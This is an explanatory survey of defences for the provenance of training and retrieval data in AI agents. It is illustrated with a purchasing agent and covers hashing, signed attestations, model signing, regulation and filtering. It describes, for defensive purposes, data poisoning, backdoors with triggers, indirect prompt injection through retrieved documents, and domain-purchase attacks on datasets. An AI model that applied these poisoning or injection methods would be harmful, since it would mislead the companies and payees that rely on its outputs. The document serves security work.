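# Securing the provenance of training and retrieval data in AI agents

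## How AI agents depend on training data and retrieved data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions such as searches, commands or payments. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with models that answer one question at a time, hold no lasting goals and do not act directly on other systems. An agent repeatedly takes in observations, plans, acts, reviews the outcome and updates what it has stored. A small error early in this loop can grow into a harmful action at the end.

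Training data sets the weights of an agent's model, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Retrieved data is text the agent fetches while it works, from company files, the web or its own earlier notes. Strangers write much of both kinds of data. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from, who handled it and how it changed. Securing provenance means making that record hard to forge and using it to decide what an agent should rely on.

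A manufacturer might use an AI agent in its purchasing department. The company rents the model from a developer and reaches it over the internet, so it has seen neither the weights nor the training data. The agent can read the company's supplier documents (price lists, contracts, invoices, safety certificates), search the web and save notes between sessions. When stock of a part runs low, the agent compares offers, picks a supplier and proposes a payment, which someone in finance approves or rejects. A thief might be able to redirect that payment without breaking into the company's network, by planting text where the agent will read it or, months earlier, in the model's training data.

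### How developers train the model

Developers build a model in stages, and different developers sometimes handle different stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most leading companies keep their training data private, so the process is best studied in an open model. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released every dataset used to train a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit.

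In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over every token in the corpus. Every document, including any forged one, adds terms to that sum.

The corpus for Olmo 3 contained 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code on GitHub and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, pages of the wrong length, heavy repetition and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced the total to 9.7 billion. None of these filters establishes who wrote a page or why. The publisher of a dataset may not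 control its contents either. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that some publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive.

Pretraining produces a base model, which, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), has a great deal of knowledge but can do almost nothing with it on command. Many developers now add a shorter stage of training on higher-quality data, called midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of maths, code and worked questions. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by about 100 billion tokens of midtraining.

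Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or agent, usually has three parts:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model had about 2.25 million examples. Some of the requests came from logs of real people's chats, and many of the answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models that other developers had built.
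- **Preference training.** The model learns to favour one answer over another. In the classic version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, people rank several answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer then trains the main model to score well with it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A cheaper method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. The Olmo team used 200,000 pairs for its reasoning models and had no one rank them. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer.
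- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models practised on about 105,000 problems. Programs checked the maths and ran the code against tests, while another Qwen model graded open-ended chat.

Training methods vary, and *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for agents whose work a program can check. The Olmo case is still instructive because little of the later data came from people the team had hired. Whoever controls a model that writes or grades example answers has some influence over every model trained on its output.

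Developers continue to collect training data after release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that in production they keep refreshing the preference data and reward models and repeat the training process. Learning from public input can expose a system to poisoning. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which updated itself from Twitter conversations, less than 24 hours after launch. NIST lists the episode as an early real-world case of poisoning.

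### How the agent retrieves documents

The purchasing company has no say in this. Its responsibility begins when it connects the rented model to its files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model as context. OpenAI's *File search*, the documentation for a widely available retrieval tool, describes settings that illustrate these steps.

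The software splits each document into chunks, which by default are 800 tokens long and overlap the previous chunk by 400 tokens. A supplier contract of 2,000 tokens becomes four chunks, and most of its sentences appear in two of them. A separate model then embeds each chunk, which means converting it into a list of numbers (here, 256). Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software stores these lists in an index it can search quickly. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, all of this happens automatically whenever someone adds a file.

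When the agent asks which approved supplier has the best price on bearings, the tool rewrites the question to suit a search engine, splits it into several searches if it is complicated, and embeds it. A standard measure of closeness between a question q and a chunk d is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which approaches 1 as the angle shrinks. The tool also runs an ordinary keyword search. It merges the two rankings, giving a chunk more credit the higher it stands in each, and then reorders the top chunks by relevance. Finally, it inserts the best ones into the model's context, next to the user's question. In *Understanding Chunking and Duplicate File Handling in OpenAI's Vector Store*, a user on OpenAI's forum quotes a default limit of 20 chunks, which at full length would be 16,000 tokens of retrieved text.

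Retrieval scores measure relevance, so a forged price list for bearings can score as high as a real one, and a forger who knows what buyers ask can make it score higher. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the path from outside source to delivered answer and warn that an attacker can influence the answer without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees.

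Language models receive data and instructions through a single channel, as NIST explains. The company's instructions to the agent, the employee's question and the supplier's PDF all arrive as one run of text, so the model may follow a sentence in the PDF that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A document can also mislead the agent without containing any instructions, for example by giving the wrong bank account.

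Web search also inserts retrieved text into the model's context, but a search company does the indexing and anyone with a website can supply the text. Agent memory consists of notes that an agent stores and retrieves in later sessions. If the agent reads a false account number on a web page on Monday and saves it, the agent retrieves the number on Friday as its own record, possibly with no indication of which page it came from.

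Outside data therefore enters the purchasing agent at these points:

| Point of entry | What comes in | Who can write it | Who can screen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code | Anyone who publishes online | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Sample requests, answers, ranked pairs | Users, contractors, other developers' models | The model's developer |
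| Reinforcement learning | Problems, tests, grades | Dataset makers, developers of grading models | The model's developer |
| Document store | Price lists, contracts, invoices | Suppliers and staff | The company |
| Web search | Current pages | Anyone with a website | The search provider; the company, if it restricts sites |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | The company |
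| Tools | Descriptions of tools and the results they return | Software vendors and whoever feeds their systems | The company, in part |

### Poison in the weights and poison in the files

Data poisoning means placing harmful content in data that a model will learn from or read. NIST reserves the term for training data and classifies tampering with documents at runtime as indirect prompt injection, whereas Xu and colleagues use "knowledge poisoning" when the harmful text is in a document store or an agent's memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that "poisoning" alone is too imprecise, because an attacker may poison a training corpus, a document store, a memory or a tool's description, and the remedies differ.

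Poisoned training data changes a model's weights. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The purchasing agent could pass every test the company runs and still misbehave when it reads one supplier's name. Poisoned retrieved data changes what the model reads on a given occasion but not its weights. The same web page can mislead an agent that retrieves it today and enter the training corpus for next year's model.

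Poisoned retrieval data and poisoned training data differ in how long they last. A poisoned document does harm only while it stays in the retrieval store and matches a user's question, although any notes the agent made from it can outlast it. Poisoning in a model's weights is present for every customer until the developer retrains or retires the model. Further training may not remove it. NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived both a customer's fine-tuning and extra safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of base model as a separate point of attack, since a customer may be fine-tuning a model that is already compromised.

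The files are easier to inspect than the rented model. The company's staff can open any document in the store, although the text that software extracts from a PDF is not always the text a person sees on the page. With the rented model, they have almost nothing to open. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with agencies in four countries, tells buyers in this position to look for assurances from the developer that the training data contained no known compromised data. Such assurances don't cover poisoned data that nobody has found, and NIST warns that finding it in a large corpus may be very difficult. Publishing the corpus helps only to a degree, because a person who spent one second on each of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would need more than 120 years, without sleep.

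The owner of a document store can delete a bad file once someone has found it. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference gives the commands for listing, changing and deleting what a store holds. The company would still have to find the notes, copies and payments that resulted from the file. A model's weights have no corresponding entry to delete, so removing the effects of bad training data may require retraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Companies usually rent larger models. Post-training took about nine of those days, so a developer who could show that the poisoned data entered during that stage might restart from the base model and save most of the expense. Showing this requires a record of which data was used at each stage. The purchasing company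 can cheaply switch to renting a different model, but it can't see that model's training history either.

All this suggests that keeping bad documents out of the store would bring a large benefit for little effort, but most defence research focuses on other stages. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, Xu and colleagues count 42 that begin by planting content before retrieval. Of the 56 defence papers, four cover defences that work mainly at that stage, by checking what enters the store or tracing a bad answer back to its source. The imbalance is large, although the survey assigns each paper to a single stage and paper counts are a poor guide to what companies do in practice.

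### Who made it, whether it changed, whether to believe it

Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves an invoice that gives new bank details for a long-standing supplier. Authenticity concerns whether the invoice came from the supplier. Integrity means that data has not changed without authorisation since a given point, such as when the supplier sent the file or when the company stored it. The US intelligence community's looser definition of integrity, which the NSA guidance adopts, also includes trust in the data's origin and lineage.

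If a company computes a digital fingerprint of each file on arrival, it can detect any later tampering. However, a file that was already false when it arrived will still pass the check.

Authentic, unaltered data can still be false or unsafe. An intruder in the supplier's billing system could issue a correctly signed, unaltered invoice that passes every technical test of authenticity, and paying it would still send the money to the intruder. An honest clerk could also mistype the account number, which would send the payment to the wrong account. Conversely, an unsigned forum post may give the correct price. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, the signed metadata that records where a file came from and who edited it, cannot by themselves show whether the content is true.

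People who work on the problem disagree about where protection is most effective. Some want everyone who makes or alters a dataset, model or document to record and sign its origin so that later users can check it. Others would rather build models and retrieval systems that still give good answers when part of the data is bad. A third group assumes that some bad data will always get through, and so limits what an agent may do with untrusted data. Others prefer to plan defences for each layer of the system, using a threat-modelling framework such as the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO to work out who might attack that layer, how, and with what effect.

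## The case for recording and signing where data comes from

Advocates of signed origin records for every dataset and document point out that poisoned data often looks harmless. A forged invoice may differ from the real one only in its account number. Poisoned training data can be even harder to spot. Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, though only when the two shared a base model. A filter searching the numbers for harmful content would have found none.

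A file's origin is easier to check than its content, because a supplier either signed the file or didn't. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, argues that content filters are in an arms race with increasingly fluent forgeries, whereas better prose doesn't help a forger who lacks the signing key. In their survey, Xu and colleagues also recommend relying more on provenance, because recent text written to poison document stores reads well and fits in with the files around it, while many defences still look for text that stands out.

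Records also help after an attack. A company that discovers a forged file can use them to work out which indexes and models used it. Banerjee adds that a developer with a tamper-proof copy of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. The copy needs to be tamper-proof because an attacker who could edit it might have removed the evidence. This check would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

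### From fingerprints to signed histories

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry* that a good function makes it very hard to find two files with the same digest, so an attacker can't easily forge an invoice that matches the digest of a real one.

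A company with thousands of documents can use a hash tree, or Merkle tree, to condense their digests into one instead of keeping a list of them all. Software hashes each document, combines the digests in pairs, and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the results until a single root hash remains.

A toy version shows what happens when someone alters a file. The purchasing company has four supplier documents, each with a two-digit digest. To combine a pair, the software adds three times the left digest to seven times the right and keeps the last two digits. (A real hash function is vastly harder to fool.)

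| | Approved store | After someone edits the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | 12 | 12 |
| Contract | 45 | 45 |
| Invoice | 30 | 64 |
| Safety certificate | 71 | 71 |
| Price list and contract combined | 51 | 51 |
| Invoice and certificate combined | 87 | 89 |
| Root hash | 62 | 76 |

The company recorded a root of 62 when it approved the store. Before the agent's next session, the software recomputes the root, gets 76 and does not load the files. It can then work down the tree to find the changed file. The digests of the price list and contract still combine to 51, so the change must be in the other pair. The certificate in that pair still matches its old digest, so the invoice is the file that changed.

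The number of levels in a tree grows slowly with the size of the collection. A million documents need 20 levels of pairing, and the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would need 32. At 32 bytes each, the digests of those 3.87 billion documents would take up about 124 gigabytes. After an authorised edit, the software recomputes only the digests on the path from the changed document to the root.

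An intruder who can edit the invoice may also be able to overwrite the recorded root. Digital signatures guard against this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to sign the root hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different root. The signer should also sign a version number and date, because otherwise an attacker could substitute an older version of the store and its genuine signature.

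A signature on a file identifies who vouched for it but not how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement of how a file, dataset or model was produced. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reviews tools that software engineers already have for this. With in-toto, the owner of a production process specifies the steps, their order and who may carry out each one. Each step then produces a signed statement that a customer can compare with the plan. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for recording how a build system made something, and defines graded levels of assurance. The first build level requires a provenance record, the second requires the build platform to sign it, and the third also requires the platform to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps that users write.

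Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs built a prototype that applies these ideas to model training. Their software hashes and checks all the inputs to a training stage, then runs the stage inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operators. When the stage ends, it signs a record of the inputs, settings and outputs. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from the finished model back to the original data. The records go into a transparency log, a hash tree where people can add entries but can't change old ones without detection.

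The Intel team tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that reranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, but the tests were preliminary and the models were tiny by current standards. Spoczynski and colleagues also report that GPUs, which developers use to train large models, offered only limited support for this kind of attestation.

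### Finding everything that an altered file has touched

Suppose nobody at the purchasing company checks the root hash until April, a month after the intruder edited the invoice. By then, the false account number is in the agent's search index and in the training data for a small model that the company uses to classify invoices. The lineage records, which list what went into each index and model, show what needs attention:

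| Item | Recorded inputs | Exposed to the edited invoice? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February search index | Store with root 62 | No | Return it to service |
| March search index | Store with root 76 | Yes | Delete it and build a new one |
| Invoice classifier, version 1 | Store with root 62 | No | Return it to service |
| Invoice classifier, version 2 | Version 1; store with root 76 | Yes | Retrain from version 1 |
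| Fraud detector | Invoice classifier, version 2 | Yes, through the classifier | Retrain from the new classifier |

The company has to rebuild everything that descends from the edited file, including the fraud detector, whose makers may never have seen the invoice. Without the records, the company would have to rebuild all five items or guess. Tracing the records can flag more than necessary, since one bad invoice among thousands may have had no effect on the classifier. It can also miss items if the records are incomplete. If the agent saved the account number as a note without recording where it came from, nobody can find the note by tracing the invoice, and finding any payments requires a separate log of the agent's actions.

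### Signing models and listing their ingredients

Banerjee warns that someone with access to the servers running a model could swap its weights for a poisoned version, no matter how carefully the developer protected the training data. The recommended defence is a signed record of how the developer trained the model and regular checks of the running weights against a reference hash.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the format treats a model as a bundle of files, such as weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A manifest lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the manifest, so the check fails if any file changes.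 The signature is in a separate file, so a publisher doesn't have to repackage the model to sign it.

Publishers must still protect their private keys, which is often the hardest part. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets them avoid keeping a long-lived key. The training software proves its identity through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, so users can verify the model after the certificate has expired. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, companies can also monitor the log for models that a rogue insider releases in their name.

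These checks help people who download models. The purchasing company has no weights to hash, so it must trust the developer or cloud provider to run the checks.

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find out which of their products contain a component found to be faulty. The equivalent for AI lists a model's datasets, base model and software. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends one such format, the CycloneDX Machine Learning Bill of Materials. SPDX, another widely used format, added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024.

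The writer of a bill of materials can leave things out. Spoczynski and colleagues list this as a threat, since a model's producer might misstate its ingredients to get around regulations. The list is more useful if it includes a hash of each ingredient, because a name like "supplier invoices, 2026" could describe many different collections. An attestation from the training system also makes the list more trustworthy, because a verifier can compare the list with the files the system loaded.

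### Applying the same controls to a document store

For its own documents, the company can start with authenticated ingestion, which means checking where a document came from before adding it to the store. Patil's design, which is for US government agencies, attaches a record to each document:

A = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

Here h is the hash of the text, s the source, τ a trust score, k the fingerprint of the signing key, t the time, and σ a signature covering the hash, source and time. Before computing the hash, the software removes invisible characters and hidden layers of text. It rejects any document in which this hidden material makes up more than 20% of the content.

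The retriever then multiplies the usual similarity score by τ^α, where τ is the trust score and α controls how much trust matters. With α = 1, a forum post with a similarity of 0.95 and a trust score of 0.3 gets 0.285. An official price list with a similarity of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.8 gets 0.64 and ranks higher. For financial questions, the design excludes any source with a trust score below 0.6. The trust scores reflect a fixed ranking of source types, so misjudging one type would distort every search that involves it.

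Each chunk in the index needs to keep the source, version and hash of its parent document. Otherwise, someone who withdraws a contract might delete one of its chunks and leave three others. Version numbers also help the agent choose the current price list when it finds two genuine ones from the same supplier.

Write permissions limit who can add or change these records. The purchasing agent needs to read approved supplier documents but not to edit them, and its own notes can go in a separate collection with a lower trust score. The company might require a second employee to approve any change to bank details.

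Revocation withdraws trust from a document or signing key. If a thief steals a supplier's key on 3 March, the company should reject anything signed with it from then on. The thief can backdate a forgery, so the company should go by when its own system or an independent log first received the document. Rollback restores the last good version of the store and then adds back the legitimate updates made since. This requires keeping old versions, and the NSA guidance recommends saving a lasting change to a data item as a new entry, with a note of what changed.

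The company also needs a trustworthy log of what the agent retrieved. *TrustChain-RAG*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that ordinary retrieval logs are often stored in databases that administrators can alter. The log should include every passage the agent received, because passages that an answer doesn't cite can still influence it, as *ProvenAI* (2026) warns.

Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Provenance checks alone, including the removal of hidden text, stopped outsiders' documents, forged signatures and hidden-text attacks. They made no difference against insiders with valid keys, whose attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. Comparing new documents with trusted ones reduced this rate to zero, but the rate was also zero when the comparisons ran without any provenance checks, so there is little evidence that signatures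 improved the full system. The experiment was also small, and the prototype only simulated public-key signatures.

Patil estimates a low overhead of about 6 milliseconds of processing per document and 10 milliseconds per question. A store of 100,000 documents would need about ten extra minutes to load and 37 megabytes of metadata.

Patil also offers a mathematical bound. If a fraction p of the documents have valid attestations and the attacker can't forge signatures, then

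attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without the defence.

When every document has a valid attestation, p = 1 and the bound is zero. For lower values of p, the bound seems too optimistic, because an attacker may need very few documents. Patil cites an earlier attack in which planting five texts in a store of millions succeeded more than 90% of the time. If 1% of such a store had no attestations, an attacker could hide five texts among thousands of unattested documents.

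D-RAG, a 2025 design by Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, gives groups of experts control of the store. Each subject has its own database and a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block is cryptographically linked to earlier ones. A member proposes new information and supplies sources for it. Other members compare the information with the sources and vote, and the information enters the database if at least 70% approve. The ledger then stores a hash of the information and a hash of its sources.

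The system hides who proposed an item and how each member voted, much as double-blind peer review hides names. A cryptographic proof shows that the proposer belongs to the group without revealing which member it is. Anonymity may reduce favouritism, but it makes incidents harder to investigate. If a member turns out to be malicious, the others can't easily find everything that member proposed.

D-RAG also replaces ordinary retrieval with a committee of computers that fetch documents, rank them with language models and combine the rankings. In tests with up to 100 participants, the cryptography for proposing and voting took less than 0.6 seconds, not counting the time experts would spend reading. Answering a question took about two minutes with 20 computers and five minutes with 100, but the computers ran one at a time, and a real network would be faster. D-RAG shows that a group can control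 what enters a database. Andersen and colleagues measured speed and ranking accuracy but didn't try to poison the database, so it's still unclear how well the group's members would spot a good forgery.

### What official bodies ask for

The NSA and its partners issued their guidance on 22 May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, addresses it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance recommends most of the controls above:

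- Keep a signed ledger of changes to data, in which nobody can alter old entries unnoticed.
- Hash data to detect tampering in storage and in transit.
- Sign the original version of each dataset, and have whoever makes a change sign the new version.
- Use signature methods that could withstand attack by a quantum computer.
- Check the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the data.

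It also suggests that buyers ask providers to put their assurances about compromised data into a formal certificate. There is no penalty for ignoring any of this advice.

In its 2024 profile of secure development practices for generative AI, NIST similarly asks developers to confirm the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before using it. Its work on agents is less advanced. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) found that a NIST concept paper on agents named five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation.

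Standards for describing datasets exist too. In 2024, the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published voluntary metadata fields covering a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. In Britain, Sackley complains in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that no standard defines a trusted training dataset and no single public body is responsible for the problem.

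Binding rules on training data mostly concern public disclosure. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and, from most companies, the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content scraped. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including who owns the data, how many data points there are, when the developer collected them and whether they include copyrighted or personal material.

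Such summaries may help a copyright holder or a curious customer, but they are of little use in a security investigation. A developer who learns that an attacker altered a web page on a certain day needs to know whether the corpus contains that version of the page and which models trained on it. Neither law requires the hashes, file versions or signed training records needed to find out. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's data and intended uses, have the same limitation. Otsuka and colleagues call a model card "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential", because it contains no cryptographic proof that the running model matches the description.

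A developer could meet both needs by keeping detailed records privately and deriving the public summary from them. Nobody can reconstruct file-level records from a list of domains.

### Adoption and costs

The clearest evidence of adoption is for finished models. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, is one of the models listed with a "signed" badge. NVIDIA's signature lets customers confirm that they have the files NVIDIA published, but it gives no information about Meta's training data.

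Datasets are further behind. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of its model-signing tool, it described datasets as a future extension. *From Model to Trust*, a talk at SciPy in July 2025, presented a way to extend the OpenSSF method to them. Xu and colleagues counted four defences for document stores, of which only two, including D-RAG, control or prove where documents came from.

Web data is the hardest to secure. For datasets that consist of web addresses, the NSA guidance sensibly recommends publishing a hash with every address so that downloaders can discard anything that has changed. This would block attackers who buy expired domains and replace their content. By the guidance's estimate, buying enough domains to poison one well-known image dataset could cost as little as $60.

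The remedy fails for pages that a developer crawls directly, because there is no earlier approved version to compare them with. The developer can hash what the crawler received, but this would preserve any poison already on the page. Few authors sign their web pages, and legitimate pages change all the time. The guidance suggests trusting information only when it appears on many different sites, and advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly to avoid it until better infrastructure exists. Developers would struggle to follow that advice, because crawled pages make up most of a corpus like Olmo 3's.

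Confidentiality is easier to manage. Developers can publish a root hash while keeping their training data secret, and later prove to an auditor whether a particular file was altered. Publishing a digest for every file would reveal more, because anyone with a copy of a book could hash it and look for a match. To prevent this, a developer might add a secret random value to each file before hashing it. Atlas uses trusted execution environments to hide data and code from the cloud company that runs the training.

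Gan and Ghodsi want users to verify models and datasets every time they load them, because insiders can tamper with files in storage. They cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Hashing GPT2-XL for this check took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. That model has 1.6 billion parameters, and current models are many times larger. Gan and Ghodsi made hashing up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets by running it on GPUs. Hashing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle to securing provenance.

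Managing keys and persuading other people to sign may be harder. A small bearings supplier that emails PDFs probably has no signing key and no plans to get one. Patil has designed, but not built, a fallback that limits how far the system trusts unsigned documents. The maximum trust score is 0.5 if the system has verified only the web address, 0.6 if it hashed the document on arrival, 0.8 if several official sources support the document, and 1.0 only with a full signed attestation. An emailed invoice that the purchasing company hashed on arrival could therefore just meet Patil's threshold of 0.6 for financial questions, so the company would be wise to set a higher threshold for changes to bank details.

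## The case for models and retrieval that tolerate bad data

A small bearings supplier could get a signing key if its customers insisted. The open web is harder to fix, because a page's owner often didn't write everything on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who add text to web pages they don't own or run, as any commenter can. If the owner signed such a page, the signature would also cover the attacker's text. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data focused on narrower routes, such as editing Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus.

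Advocates of robustness assume that some poison will get into the data, and try to limit its effect or detect it later. Engineers have long designed computer networks on the same principle, so that the networks reach the right result even if a minority of the machines send false messages. The cause of the bad data also doesn't matter. A purchasing agent that can tolerate one false price list will give the right answer whether a forger wrote the list, an insider signed it with a valid key, or a clerk made a typing error.

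Unlike content filters, some of these methods come with a certificate, which here means a mathematical proof that a stated number of bad records or passages can't change the result, whatever they contain. These certificates are unrelated to the ones that authenticate signing keys.

### Filtering and deduplication

Most developers filter their data anyway. Pretraining corpora contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a practical filter applies a fast test to everything and a slower one to whatever looks suspicious. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a pipeline for removing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program counts the blocklisted terms in each document and keeps any document with two or fewer. This step clears 91.58% of the pretraining data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then scores the remaining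 documents, and the pipeline drops those above a threshold. This method suits dangerous topics that have their own vocabulary, but not errors such as a false account number, which uses the same vocabulary as a real one.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies by looking for pages that share many of the same word sequences. An attacker who puts the same page on a thousand sites might therefore end up with only one copy in the training data. But if the attacker pastes the same comment under a thousand different articles, the pages still differ, and only a method that looks for repeated passages would catch it. A language model can also reword each copy with little effort, which makes detection harder.

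Filters can work well against attackers who make no effort to hide. *Winter Soldier* (2025) did not try to disguise its poisoned texts, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality.

Poison that resembles ordinary training data is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, all in the form of questions and answers. The team tried several anomaly detectors, as well as a language model that judged each example for safety, relevance and other qualities. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and still missed the majority. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, P, with the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, R, as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect filter scores 1.)

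Another method removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that poison takes longer to learn than clean data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of which were poisoned. Discarding the hardest half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have. This poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and refusals were easy to learn.

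A filter that misses only a few poisoned examples could still let an attack succeed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. If an attack needs 100 poisoned documents to get past a filter that removes 90% of them, the attacker must plant 1,000. That takes more work and is easier to notice, but a determined attacker may still manage it.

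### Splitting the training data and taking a vote

A developer can limit each record's influence by training many models on separate parts of the data. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers.

Suppose the purchasing company wants a classifier that labels invoices "routine" or "suspicious". A hash function assigns each training invoice to one of 50 groups, or shards, and the company trains a separate model on each shard. When a new invoice arrives, all 50 models classify it, and the company uses the majority label.

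A record's shard must depend only on the record's contents. If the company assigned invoices to shards in order of arrival, one forged invoice near the start would push every later invoice into a different shard and might change all 50 models. If a hash of the contents determines the shard instead, adding or removing a record affects only one shard, and therefore one model and at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sorted the records in each shard and fixed the random numbers used in training.

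Suppose 36 models label an invoice "suspicious" and 14 label it "routine". An attacker who can add r records to the training data can change at most r models. At worst, each changed model switches its vote from "suspicious" to "routine", leaving 36 − r votes to 14 + r. Ten poisoned records therefore can't change the label, whatever they contain, because "suspicious" still wins by at least 26 to 24. With eleven, the vote could tie at 25 each, and the outcome would depend on the rule for breaking ties.

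In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of changes that the vote is certain to withstand is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the invoice, this gives 10 or 11. Editing an existing record counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, possibly in a different shard. The company is therefore safe against ten added invoices but only five edited ones.

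The certificate shows that the attacker didn't change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong, since 36 models trained on unpoisoned data can all make the same mistake. The certificate also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the attacker can't make the trigger work without poisoning the training data.

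Levine and Feizi tested the method on two sets of small images, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object). The last column below shows how many records could be added or removed while the ensemble still guaranteed a correct answer for half the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
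|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
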